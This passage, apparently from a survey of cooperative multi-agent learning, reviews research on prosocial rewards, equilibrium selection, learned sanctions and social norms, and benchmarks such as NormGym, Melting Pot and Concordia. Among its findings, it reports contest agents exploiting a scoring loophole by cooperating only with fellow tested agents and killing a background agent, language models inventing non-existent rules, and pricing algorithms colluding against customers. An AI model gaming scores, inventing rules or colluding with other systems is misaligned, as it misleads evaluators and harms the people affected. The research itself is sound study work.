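In a larger group, the equilibrium reached depends on who plays with whom. Suppose that five agents all play with one another and that only one is prosocial. If that agent always hunts and the others hunt half the time, a selfish agent's partners hunt 62.5% of the time on average, which is below the 75% needed to make hunting its better choice. If the prosocial agent is instead at the centre of a star, the other four play only with it, so each has a partner that always hunts, just as the selfish agent does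 in a pair. Peysakhovich and Lerer's simulations with five agents fit this reasoning: a prosocial agent at the centre of a star made the good outcome much more likely, while one in a fully connected group had little influence.

They also tested a minimum-effort game like the one in the human experiments. Five agents rarely coordinated on the best equilibrium, even when all of them were prosocial and the reward for effort was high. In the joining game, one agent can do little because success depends on everybody. Suppose eight agents each join half the time. If one of them starts always joining, the chance that all seven of another agent's partners join rises from 0.8% to 1.6%. If six always joined and the other two joined half the time, each of those two would only just break even by joining.

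Random exploration also has to reach the good outcome often enough for agents to learn from it. In one of Peysakhovich and Lerer's simulated worlds, a stag chases the nearest agent. Two agents who step on it together gain 5 points each, but an agent who does so alone loses points. Early in training, the chased agent tends to run into the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learns to keep away, and making only one agent prosocial had little effect. In another world, picking a young plant gives the picker 1 point, while picking a ripe one gives each agent 2 points. Agents often come across ripe plants by chance, and making only one agent prosocial did help in this world.

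Prosocial rewards also have drawbacks. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner can exploit a prosocial agent. If the partner does not adapt, the agent keeps taking a risk that never brings a benefit. When an agent has little influence on its partners' payoffs, including those payoffs in its reward mostly adds noise, which slows learning.

### Searching for the best equilibrium

Prosocial rewards make a group more likely to reach a good equilibrium but don't guarantee it. Several methods search directly for an equilibrium with high welfare, but they need more information or more cooperation from the agents.

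If one designer trains all the agents, a single program can search for a good equilibrium. In *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (2022), Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues give each agent a goal and measure welfare as the average probability that the agents achieve their goals. Their program trains the agents to work together on different combinations of goals and ranks the resulting joint policies by welfare. Starting with the highest-ranked policy, it checks how much each agent could gain by deviating if all the others united to punish it. The program accepts the first joint policy in which no agent could gain more than a small margin by deviating.

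In one example, four cars with conflicting goals reach a junction, and at most three can succeed. The joint policy with the highest welfare requires the fourth car to wait. The program rejects this policy because the fourth car could slip into a gap between the others, and they could not stop it. The program eventually accepts a policy in which two cars succeed.

In a version with five cars, the program reached an average welfare of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for a method that picks the best equilibrium one step at a time. That method did better in a version where all the cars could succeed, with 0.98 against 0.90, but it finished only four of ten runs within 24 hours. The program does not always find the best equilibrium, because it searches only some of the possible policies. In one version, its solution had two successful cars, although an equilibrium with three existed.

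The method requires a stated goal for every agent and a simulator that can restart from any situation it has already visited. It also relies on punishments, as the folk theorem does, without checking that the punishers would have an incentive to carry them out.

Agents can also search for a good equilibrium by themselves if they share enough information about their payoffs. In *Social Optimum Equilibrium Selection for Distributed Multi-Agent Optimization* (Nguyen, White and Nguyen, 2023), each player tells every other player, after each round, what it would have earned if the other had moved differently. Each player can then work out which of its own moves would have raised the group's total payoff, and makes those moves more often.

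A group can still get stuck. If all eight players stay out in the joining game, the total is 16, and a single player who joins lowers it to 14. Nguyen and colleagues therefore have players keep trying random moves, at a slowly falling rate, and stay with any combination that matches the best total found so far. The method assumes that players report their payoffs truthfully and try to raise the group's total instead of their own, which removes most of the difficulty of a social dilemma.

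*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) presents a method that needs much less communication. Each agent knows only the payoffs it has received. It picks a move at random and mostly plays it for a fixed number of rounds, called a phase, while occasionally trying its other moves. If another move would have given it a noticeably higher payoff, it signals that it is discontent. Otherwise, the higher its payoff, the more likely it is to signal that it is content. At the end, each agent commits to the move it played most often when everyone was content.

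In the joining game, suppose an agent that could not have done better with the other move signals content with probability 1 for a payoff of 4 and 1/4 for a payoff of 2. Eight agents all join in about one phase out of 256, and all stay out equally often. In every other combination, at least one agent would have done better with the other move and is discontent. All eight signal content whenever they all join, but when they all stay out, the chance of this is (1/4)^8, or 1 in 65,536. The agents therefore almost certainly commit to joining.

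This works where independent learning fails, because the agents keep each combination fixed long enough to judge it. But they must find the good combination by chance, and each extra player doubles the time this takes. With 20 players, only about one phase in a million would have everyone joining in.

Earlier versions of the method required every agent to receive signals from every other agent. Kiremitci and Sayin's agents communicate only with their neighbours, over links that can fail, and pass on dated tables of everyone's recent signals. The method still requires agents to signal honestly, because an agent that disliked the best equilibrium could block it by always claiming to be discontent when the others tried it.

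### When players prefer different equilibria

The best equilibrium of a stag hunt is best for everyone, so nobody has a reason to block it. In many other games, players all want to coordinate but disagree about which outcome to coordinate on, as the agents with different favourite colours did in the berry game. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study a small example in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. They can also agree to let a coin toss decide between B and S.

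| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Product | Worst-off player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 4 | 1 | **5** | 4 | 1 |
| Both choose S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | **2** |
| Coin toss (average) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | **4.5** | 1.5 |

B has the highest total payoff, S is best for the worst-off player, and the coin toss has the highest product of the players' gains over the zero they get if they fail to agree. All three measures are impartial, meaning that swapping the players would not change the result.

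There are arguments for each measure. Adding the payoffs makes sense only if the two players' points are comparable. If player 2's points were doubled, B and S would have the same sum, but the coin toss would still have the highest product. Maximizing the worst-off player's payoff protects player 2, but choosing S over B gives player 2 only one more point and leaves player 1 with two fewer.

Impartial measures rule out some outcomes. If one equilibrium gives the players 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11, no impartial measure would select the second. The measures also agree when the game is symmetric. If B gave the players 3 and 2 and S gave them 2 and 3, a coin toss would be fair and lose nothing. Disagreement is a problem in lopsided games, where two reasonable designers can choose different measures.

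Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when such designers train their agents separately. They used LOLA agents, which predict how their partner will learn, and a version of approximate tit-for-tat that can define cooperation by any welfare measure. Some of the tit-for-tat agents used the sum of the players' payoffs as their measure, and others used one that penalised inequality. In the prisoner's dilemma and Coins, agents that had not trained together usually cooperated, because these games have only one obvious way to cooperate.

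In the B-or-S game and a lopsided version of Coins, agents did well with the partners they had trained with, slightly worse with agents from other training runs that used the same welfare measure, and much worse with agents from runs that used a different one. Stastny and colleagues scored each pair by whichever measure was most favourable to it, so the drop did not come only from judging agents by a measure they had not been trained on. LOLA agents have no explicit welfare measure, but they settled on B in some training runs and S in others, so they had the same problem with partners from other runs.

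Nobody can gain by defecting in the B-or-S game, so these failures came only from disagreement. In the lopsided Coins game, players can also gain by defecting, and the agents sometimes mistook disagreement for defection. Always collecting the shared coins together gives the highest total but favours one player, so an agent that dislikes inequality expects the worse-off player to take an extra coin now and then. Agents trained to maximise the sum counted some of these moves as defections and punished them. A rule for punishing defectors can therefore destroy cooperation between agents that are both trying to cooperate.

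To avoid this, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable measures. If a partner's behaviour fits a different measure on the list, the agent picks again at random from its list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. Pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. However, the researchers wrote the lists by hand, and the agents knew each other's payoffs, which separately trained agents often would not. A larger group might settle on one rule if its members punish departures from it consistently enough for others to learn it.

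Flexible agents are also easy to exploit. Suppose each designer in the B-or-S game can build either a flexible agent, which accepts either outcome, or one that insists on its owner's favourite. Suppose also that two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on B or S. The average payoffs once the agents have settled are as follows, with player 1's first.

| | Player 2 is flexible | Player 2 insists on S |
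|---|---|---|
| Player 1 is flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 insists on B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each designer does better with a stubborn agent if the other builds a flexible one, but two stubborn agents earn nothing. This choice of agents is a game that again has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, with payoffs of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, so the designers face the same disagreement they built their agents to resolve.

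## Can learned sanctions decide which rule a group follows?

Separately designed agents may never agree on a measure of welfare, but they could still settle on one rule if they punish agents that break it. A rule that a group enforces this way is a social norm. It can make free-riding unprofitable and indicate which equilibrium to play.

In the two-pot game from the first section, where players gain nothing if they split evenly between the pots, sanctions must both deter free-riding and settle which pot to fill. When everyone gives to the left pot, a player can still raise its earnings from 32 tokens to 44 by keeping its own tokens. A fine of 15 tokens for keeping them cuts this to 29, which makes free-riding worse than giving, but the players may still split between the pots. A fine for doing anything except giving to the left pot meets both requirements, and the equivalent fine favoring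 the right pot would work just as well.

People also seem to benefit from this combination. The public goods experiment in *Punish and Voice* compared punishment, messages and both together, and punishment raised cooperation when people combined it with a signal of the norm.

### How the Classifier Norm Model works

Agents rarely learn to punish unless punishing benefits them directly. Vinitsky and colleagues' Classifier Norm Model gives agents a built-in motive to punish whatever the group punishes, but the agents must learn what that is.

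The agents can zap others nearby by firing a beam at them. An agent has a sanctioning opportunity whenever another agent is in range. Zapping that agent counts as disapproval, and not zapping it counts as approval.

All agents receive a public record of every opportunity to punish: who could have zapped whom, what the potential punisher saw, and whether it fired. They don't see each other's rewards or policies. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to drivers honking at one another. A self-driving car could learn from honks even if the other cars came from competing companies or had human drivers.

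Each agent uses the records to train its own classifier, a neural network that predicts whether a potential punisher would zap, based on what that punisher saw. Zaps are rare, so each round of training uses 32 opportunities that ended in a zap and 1,024 that did not, and gives the two groups equal total weight. With this weighting, the classifier should label a situation as disapproved if it draws zaps more often than average, even if agents usually don't punish it.

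Suppose that red-berry and green-berry planters are equally common, and that others zap the red planters at 3% of opportunities and the green planters at 1%. A well-trained classifier would then output about 60% for red and 33% for green. Because the cut-off is 50%, the classifier would label planting red as disapproved.

The built-in motive makes agents act on these labels. An agent gets a small bonus for zapping in a situation its classifier labels as disapproved, and a penalty twice as large for zapping in any other situation. If it doesn't zap, it gets neither.

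In the example, agents would now zap red planters more often and green planters less. The next records would show a wider difference, the classifiers' predictions would become more certain, and red planters would learn that they get zapped less if they switch to green. In this way, a small imbalance in early, almost random behavior can grow into a rule. The classifiers also learn from the zaps agents use against rivals to get at food.

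### Which rules the groups settled on

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the design in two worlds where agents have to do work and direct it towards the same goal. One is a version of the earlier berry game, with 16 agents and three colours. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, half get twice as much from green, and none prefer blue. The other is the world from the first section with two kinds of pollution.

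In both worlds, an agent takes on the colour of the work it last did and tends to turn grey when it eats, so others can usually recognise a free rider. A zap freezes its target for 25 steps. If another zap hits the target within about 50 steps, it loses 10 points and disappears for 25 steps.

The comparison agents used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and could zap too, but they had no motive to punish what the group punished. In the berry world, groups with this motive came to plant an average of more than half of the field in one colour over 20 runs. They also earned more than the comparison groups, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. In ten runs in the pollution world, groups with the motive concentrated on one kind of pollution and again earned more.

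Agents with the motive punished departures from their group's established colour more heavily than agents in the comparison groups did. Their groups did not succeed by zapping less, since they zapped about as often as the comparison groups in the berry world and more often in the pollution world.

But some groups settled on blue, although every agent would do at least as well with red or green. This can occur if an early group happens to plant blue berries and zap free riders, because its members then learn to approve of planting blue. If each colour grows in proportion to its share of the field and agents eat whatever they find, an all-red field yields an average of 1.5 points per berry and an all-blue field yields 1. A field split equally between the three colours produces only a third as many berries, worth an average of 1.33 points each. For every point from the blue field, agents would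 get 1.5 from the red field and 0.44 from the mixed one. Even a poor rule like planting blue can be much better than no rule, which makes it harder to abandon.

The agents' learned behaviour illustrates Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can stabilise almost anything. However, the mostly blue fields drifted slightly towards the end of training, and Vinitsky and colleagues suggest this may be because no agent prefers blue.

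They then changed parts of the design in the pollution world, with ten runs for each change.

| Change to the design | Effect on the group's earnings |
|---|---|
| Classifiers keep learning throughout training | Early peak, then a rapid fall |
| Agents learn only from the zaps they observe themselves | Lower than with public records, but above the comparison group |
| Bonus and penalty are equal, and smaller than the reward for an apple | Slightly lower, but above the comparison group |

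The first change matters most, because the standard design freezes the classifiers after 50 million steps of training. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest two reasons why groups might need this. Once free riders have disappeared, the classifiers may forget how to classify them, and free-riding can return. Or agents may keep zapping cooperators by accident, which teaches the classifiers to label cooperation as disapproved. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a group that stops free-riding can then lose the knowledge it used to do so. Freezing the classifiers prevents this, but it also prevents agents from revising their idea of what the group disapproves of.

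The design also requires violations that other agents can see. The classifier takes a single image as input, so it depends on colours that show what agents have just done. Vinitsky and colleagues think a classifier given short video clips could learn other norms. They don't have a full explanation of how groups select an equilibrium, and they acknowledge that in some games the design might select only harmful norms.

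### How a taboo helps with a delayed harm

A group can also benefit from a rule that its members don't understand. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studies a world where agents earn 4 points for each berry they eat, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, it starts earning only 1 point per berry. Berries are plentiful and the poison harms only the agent that eats it, so this is not a social dilemma. Instead, agents have to work out which of the many berries they ate earlier caused the harm.

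Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, compared groups with and without a taboo on the poisonous berry. Agents without the taboo never learned to avoid the berry. With the taboo, an agent that ate the berry changed colour to the other agents but could not see the change itself. Any agent that zapped the offender gained 15 points, and the offender lost 35. An agent that zapped one that had not broken the taboo lost 20 points, and its target still lost 35.

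The penalty can arrive long before the poison takes effect, so agents connect the berry with the penalty more easily than with the poison. They first learned not to zap agents who had done nothing wrong, then got better at zapping offenders, and only after that learned to avoid the berry.

Each justified zap lowers the group's total score by 20 points, because the offender loses 35 and the punisher gains 15. A poisoned agent loses 3 points on every later berry, so a zap benefits the group if it prevents a poisoning that would have affected at least seven berries. Once the agents had learned the taboo, groups with it scored higher than groups without it, even after subtracting the losses from punishment.

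### Why a pointless taboo can also help

In a third version, the agents also faced a taboo on a harmless berry. Zapping an agent for eating it took as many points from the group as zapping one for eating a poisonous berry, but prevented no poisoning. These groups still earned the most points for part of the training.

Later in training, groups with two forbidden berries ate fewer forbidden berries in total than groups with one. Köster and colleagues explain this by the difference between enforcing a rule and following it. To punish, an agent has to spot a marked offender, approach it and aim, whichever taboo the offender broke, but to comply, it has to learn to recognise each forbidden berry separately. The second taboo produced more offenders early in training, which gave agents more practice at punishing. They then punished eaters of the poisonous berry more reliably, which helped everyone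 learn to avoid it.

The researchers trained 15 populations with each set of rules and divided the training into ten periods. The extra taboo significantly raised the group's total reward in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, but had no significant benefit in the other seven. The results for the fourth and fifth periods remained significant after a correction for testing ten periods. In the 2020 paper, Köster and colleagues report that agents with the extra taboo avoided poison better throughout training, but did not always earn a higher total reward. They suggest that the losses from maintaining a useless rule may be one reason.

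Results from populations with a single taboo support the practice explanation. Those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the next fifth (a correlation of −0.79). The correlation was weaker with two taboos (−0.39) and not statistically significant, but those populations all punished a lot early on, so they differed less from one another.

Köster and colleagues also tested trained agents one at a time, with learning turned off, by placing each in an otherwise empty room with either a berry or a marked player. Agents trained with the extra taboo zapped the marked player sooner and were less inclined to eat the poisonous berry. This is stronger evidence of what each agent learned than the behaviour of whole groups, because agents in a group also react to one another.

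The benefit tended to be larger with more players, more kinds of berries, or a longer delay before the poison took effect, though the increase was not steady. Some populations with one taboo relapsed into zapping innocent agents, but none with two taboos did.

The extra taboo helps only if the agents still need the practice. A designer might provide it in other ways, such as training agents against programmed offenders, without leaving the group with a useless rule.

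### Pointless rules as a source of information

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) had given a different reason why pointless rules might help. Its agents already know how to punish but don't know how many others are willing to.

In the model, members of a group meet in random pairs, and an outsider may break a rule against one of them, the potential victim. The outsider obeys if the other member, the bystander, is a punisher. Under an important rule, the potential victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. Under a pointless rule, the potential victim's payoff is 0 either way, but they still see whether the bystander is a punisher. Members use what they see to decide whether to stay in the group or leave for a payoff of 0. If signalling that one is a punisher doesn't lower a member's payoff, staying is worthwhile only when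 more than half the members are punishers.

Pointless rules add meetings without replacing the important ones. If nine in ten meetings involve a pointless rule, a member observes ten bystanders for every meeting in which it could lose something. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, without a signalling cost, members lose almost nothing through uncertainty as the share of pointless meetings approaches 100%.

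They also simulated groups of 100 members, 60% of them punishers, who had become unsure how many punishers there were. When signalling reduced payoffs only slightly and 90% of meetings concerned pointless rules, about three quarters of the groups survived for 250 important meetings per member, and about 50 members stayed on average. Groups with fewer pointless rules lost most of their members before stabilising. When only 40% were punishers, groups with many pointless rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members because they would have lost by staying.

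When members had a good idea of how many punishers there were, pointless rules made groups more likely to collapse. Suppose signalling that it will punish lowers a punisher's payoff by 0.02 in every meeting. If 90% of meetings concern pointless rules, the punisher loses 0.2 for each important meeting. If 60% of members are punishers, an important meeting gives the potential victim 0.2 on average. A member is the potential victim half the time, so its average gain is 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 a punisher loses by signalling.

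In both this model and the berry experiments, a pointless rule helps a group while it has something to learn and hinders it afterwards. But members of the simulated groups are punishers or non-punishers from the start, so the model doesn't test whether agents would learn to punish.

### Can current models work out a group's rule?

An agent that joins a group has to discover the group's rules before it can follow them. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether large language models can do this. The model controls a newcomer in a simulated café with five to nine other agents, which follow programmed instructions. The newcomer has its own errands, such as taking a seat and then leaving, and a hidden rule applies to everyone.

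There are 50 such rules, all arbitrary so that a model can't rely on familiar customs. A rule may forbid leaving by the bottom door, allow movement only on even-numbered turns, require a zigzag queue or assign seats by shirt colour. When an agent breaks the rule, everyone sees a red cross appear on that agent. The newcomer loses 20 points for each violation and earns 10 for each completed errand.

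The newcomer has 200 steps to learn, and at each step it writes down what it believes the rule is. Its final belief then stays fixed while it attempts new errands in the same café and in a different place, such as a library. The shortest route always breaks the rule, so the newcomer cannot comply by accident. It succeeds only if it completes both errands without breaking the rule.

| Newcomer | Success in the same café | Success in a different place |
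|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its errands in the café, so the errands were not the obstacle. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it knew the rule, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule. For the human result, fifty people each tried two rules from a set of 25, and Li and colleagues counted only the best performance on each rule. The comparison therefore shows that people can solve the tasks, but not how far the models fall short of a typical person.

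The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from seeing others break the rule, and hardly anything from seeing others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's hypothesis was that agents had to keep their distance from members of other colour groups. It observed 173 unpenalized moves that contradicted this, but revised the hypothesis only after receiving a penalty itself. Human participants said they relied mostly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

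The models also invented rules. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol split each final belief into separate rules and compare them with the true one. Of Opus 5's rules, 43% had no basis in the true rule, and another 29% only repeated the model's instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol stated fewer rules, and 34% of them were at least partly correct. Because GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own beliefs as well as the other models', the comparison between models is less reliable than the general finding that they invented rules.

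Invented rules could do more harm in a group that learns from sanctions. If a newcomer punished violations of an imaginary rule, the others might learn from those punishments and adopt the rule. NormGym cannot test this, because its newcomer can move or wait but cannot punish anyone, and the other agents never learn.

Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. The best training method raised the model's success from 0% to 13.7%, but its beliefs still hardly changed after it watched others.

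### The motive to conform comes from the designers

Each of these experiments gave agents a reason to uphold a norm. Vinitsky and colleagues gave theirs a bonus for punishing what the group punishes. In the berry experiments, agents received 15 points for each justified zap, and in NormGym they lost twice the value of an errand for each violation. The experiments therefore show what agents do once conformity or enforcement is rewarded, not that selfish learners would develop such a motive on their own. The comparison groups in the work by Vinitsky and colleagues had the same beam and struggled to cooperate, which suggests that selfish learners often would not.

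Still, the bonus in the Classifier Norm Model does not favour red over green, planting over free-riding, or any other particular rule. The agents' sanctions determined which rule each group followed, and the groups that settled on blue show that the designers had not chosen a good rule for them. The other experiments cannot show this, because the experimenters fixed the rules in advance.

The motive may also be less artificial than it looks. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that early norm enforcement in children needs no special instinct. People tend to like what is familiar and dislike the unexpected, so they are friendlier to those who behave as usual. The way people punish violations also differs between societies, which *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* takes as a sign that people can learn how to punish. If so, a designer might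 get a similar effect by giving agents a general preference for predictable behaviour. But the designer would still have added that preference, and it could make agents hostile to harmless novelty.

A group with this motive could also be open to second-order free riders. An agent without the bonus could follow the rule to avoid zaps, leave the punishing to others, and spend the saved time eating. Vinitsky and colleagues gave the motive to every agent in a group, so their results do not show how many agents could lack it before a norm broke down.

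## How can a test show that cooperation would survive a defector?

Agents that score well in self-play cooperate with partners who also cooperate, so their score doesn't show how they would treat a defector.

In the four-player public goods game, unconditional cooperators always give all 20 tokens, while punishers also give all 20 but fine anyone who doesn't. In a group made up entirely of either type, each member earns 32 tokens per round and nobody imposes a fine. If a defector replaces one member, it earns 44 tokens among unconditional cooperators. Among punishers, four fines reduce this to 32, so it gains nothing by defecting.

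The inserted defector reveals the difference between the groups, but their scores also depend on how it reacts. These are the average earnings per round of the three original members over ten rounds:

| Original members | Defector never changes | Defector gives from the second round on |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperators | 24.0 | – |
| Punishers | 22.7 | 31.1 |

The dash marks an unlikely case, since unconditional cooperators give a defector no reason to change. Against a defector programmed never to change, the punishers earn less than the unconditional cooperators because they keep paying for fines that have no effect. An experimenter who used only such defectors and looked only at earnings would conclude that being ready to punish is a weakness.

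### How Melting Pot introduces strangers

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) presents a suite of tests in which agents play with strangers. Each test, called a scenario, combines a simulated world, called the substrate, with a background population of pre-trained agents. The agents under test can train in the substrate without limit, but they first meet the background population in the test. Their networks stay fixed during the test, though the agents can still react to what they have seen earlier in the game.

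The first version of Melting Pot had 21 worlds and over 80 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 worlds and 250 scenarios, and added support for games in which players have different roles.

The researchers create a background agent by choosing a behaviour and rewarding an agent for it during training. For more complicated behaviour, they train several simple skills and write a short program that switches between them. One such agent helps clean a river only while others are cleaning it. The researchers then watch each candidate play 10 to 30 games and reject it if it doesn't behave as intended.

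Resident scenarios put the tested agents in the majority and usually test whether their cooperation withstands a few strangers. In visitor scenarios, the tested agents are in the minority and often have to fit in with the others' customs. In universalization scenarios, every player is a copy of the same agent, which exposes agents that rely on somebody else to do the work.

The score is the average reward of the tested agents, excluding the background population's reward. Leibo and colleagues rescale it so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is often an agent that moves at random, and the best is often an "exploiter" trained directly on the scenario.

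### What happened when strangers joined

One scenario that calls for sanctions uses a 16-agent version of the apple-harvesting world. Two of the agents are intruders that overharvest and often fire a beam at other players. To succeed, the 14 tested agents have to harvest with restraint and use their own beams to keep the intruders away from the apples. Another scenario has six intruders.

Leibo and colleagues compared agents trained to maximize their own reward with agents trained to maximize the group's average reward. The table shows the rewards of agents trained with V-MPO, the algorithm with the best overall results.

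| Who plays | Trained for own reward | Trained for group reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only agents that trained together | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| 14 tested agents and 2 intruders | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| 10 tested agents and 6 intruders | 15.9 | 13.4 |

In self-play, the agents trained for group reward earned four times as much as the selfish ones, which did worse than agents moving at random (30.0). Two intruders removed most of this advantage, and six reversed it. Intruders could do little further harm to the selfish agents because those agents were already overharvesting.

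One scenario in the game Cleanup places four tested agents with three free riders, who eat apples and never clean the river. The tested agents succeed if they keep the river clean enough for apples to grow. The V-MPO agents trained for group reward earned 188.6 each in self-play but only 28.4 in this scenario. The main reason may be a shortage of cleaners rather than a failure to punish. The agents had probably divided the work between cleaners and eaters during training, so a random draw of four could easily contain too few cleaners. Even with no outside free riders, they earned just 13.5 when all seven players were copies of one agent.

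Other scenarios require agents to accept a convention they wouldn't have chosen. In the berry game, four tested agents who prefer red berries join twelve who persistently plant green ones. The newcomers are meant to give up on red and help plant green. Among agents that learned with an algorithm called OPRE, those trained for group reward earned 92 points in self-play, while selfish agents earned 61. When they joined the green planters, the group-reward agents earned 39 and the selfish agents earned 140.

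The selfish agents could have scored well by adopting the convention, or by planting nothing and eating the berries that others had grown. An experimenter would have to count what the agents planted to know whether they had adopted the convention.

Another river scenario tests whether agents mistake an unfamiliar way of cooperating for defection. The background agents alternate between eating for 250 steps and cleaning for 250, starting with eating. An agent that stops cooperating for good as soon as it sees free-riding would retaliate during the first 250 steps and miss the benefit of the later cleaning. It would do better to clean while the others eat, then eat while they clean.

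Across the suite, agents trained for group reward usually scored lower than selfish ones. Leibo and colleagues attribute this partly to self-play, in which these agents learned only to cooperate, which made them easy for defectors to exploit. Group rewards also make it harder for an agent to learn which of its moves helped. But in Cleanup, only agents trained for group reward learned to do significantly better than random agents. The background agents, whose rewards don't count towards the score, also earned more on average when playing with agents trained for group reward.

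The individual comparisons are less certain than the overall pattern, because Leibo and colleagues trained each type of agent only once in each world. Some scenarios also reward defection, so a high average score in Melting Pot doesn't always mean that an agent cooperates well. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a tested agent joins seven unconditional cooperators, and the designers recommend exploiting them.

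### What contestants did to win

A contest in 2023 showed how much the choice of score matters. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 600 participants designed agents for four worlds, including Cleanup, the berry game and a prisoner's dilemma. In the final phase, 23 teams entered agents, which played 51 scenarios that the teams could not inspect. Eight teams beat the organisers' best baseline agent.

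The winning entry followed rules that its designers had written separately for each world, rather than learned behaviour. Some of the rules told fellow tested agents from background agents. These last rules exploited a loophole, because an agent could raise its team's score by cooperating only with other tested agents. In a video that Trivedi and colleagues describe, two tested agents work together to kill the only background agent, then share the territory.

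The organisers wanted to promote social welfare, which they defined as the sum of all players' rewards, but they ranked teams by the tested agents' rewards alone. A player who defects in the public goods game, for example, raises its own reward but lowers the total. In the contest, high-scoring teams often left the background agents with low rewards, especially teams that used hand-written rules.

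The top two teams also ranked highly because of their results in a few worlds and did very poorly in others. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that a future contest should rank teams separately in each world, use more varied scenarios, and measure welfare in several ways. They suspect that the final scenarios were too similar to the ones teams had practised on. Teams had also received scores on 12 of the 51 final scenarios during an earlier phase and could adjust their agents in response, so the final did not test agents only with strangers.

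### Language agents among strangers

The organisers' next contest applied the same approach to agents that communicate in ordinary language. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest and its results. In Concordia, a simulation program, each agent reads a description of its situation and writes what it will try to do. Another program, the Game Master, determines what happens.

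Agents faced five kinds of situation. In one, workers decide each day whether to strike or work. If enough of them strike, the boss faces pressure to raise everyone's wages, but each worker can earn money by working while the others strike. In the other four, friends choose a pub, merchants haggle, villages negotiate a defence against raiders, and contestants on a reality show play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Agents played both as the majority and as the minority, in new settings and with unfamiliar partners.

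All 25 teams had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which kept teams with larger budgets from winning by using a stronger one. Each team designed the program around the model. This program might store memories, do calculations or tell the model how to approach a decision. Using only one model also limits what we can learn from the results about stronger models.

The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five did significantly better than the "rational agent" baseline. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. Average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The lowest-scoring agents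 were particularly weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

That last result is the most relevant to defectors, but it is hard to separate from the others. Only the strike and the reality show had the label for discouraging antisocial behaviour, and both also had the labels for persuasion and calculation. The agents may have struggled with any of these, or with something else about the two situations. They also had to discourage others mainly through what they said and how they played, so the contest did not test whether they would pay to fine someone.

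The final shows how much an agent's ranking can depend on its partners. The top five agents from the first phase played one another and the baseline. The first-phase leader finished last, behind the baseline, and the fourth-placed agent won. Some reshuffling was likely because the five had started with very similar ratings, but the gap between first and last in the final was about five times the earlier gap between the highest- and lowest-rated finalists.

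Smith and colleagues also report that several teams' agents scored much higher on the practice scenarios than in the evaluation, which suggests the teams had fitted their designs to the practice scenarios. The evaluation had only 14 scenarios, and the model sometimes produced output that made no sense in the game. A low score can therefore result from a weak model or a narrow design, not only from a lack of cooperative skill.

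### Forcing one agent to defect

An experimenter can make one member of a cooperating group defect, instead of bringing in a stranger, and watch what the others do. Emilio Calvano and colleagues did this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), a study of programs that set prices for competing firms. Cooperation here means keeping prices high, which benefits the firms but makes their customers pay more.

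In the basic version, two Q-learners each choose one of 15 prices every period, knowing only the previous period's prices. The discount factor is 0.95. A firm's profit depends on both prices. The following profits are calculated from the study's demand formula.

| Prices | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the monopoly price (1.92) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Firm 1 cuts its price to 1.66 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
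| Both charge the competitive price (1.47) | 0.22 | 0.22 |

A firm that undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price gains about 0.07 in one period. If both then charge the competitive price for one period, the firm that undercut loses about 0.11, so even a short price war makes the cut unprofitable.

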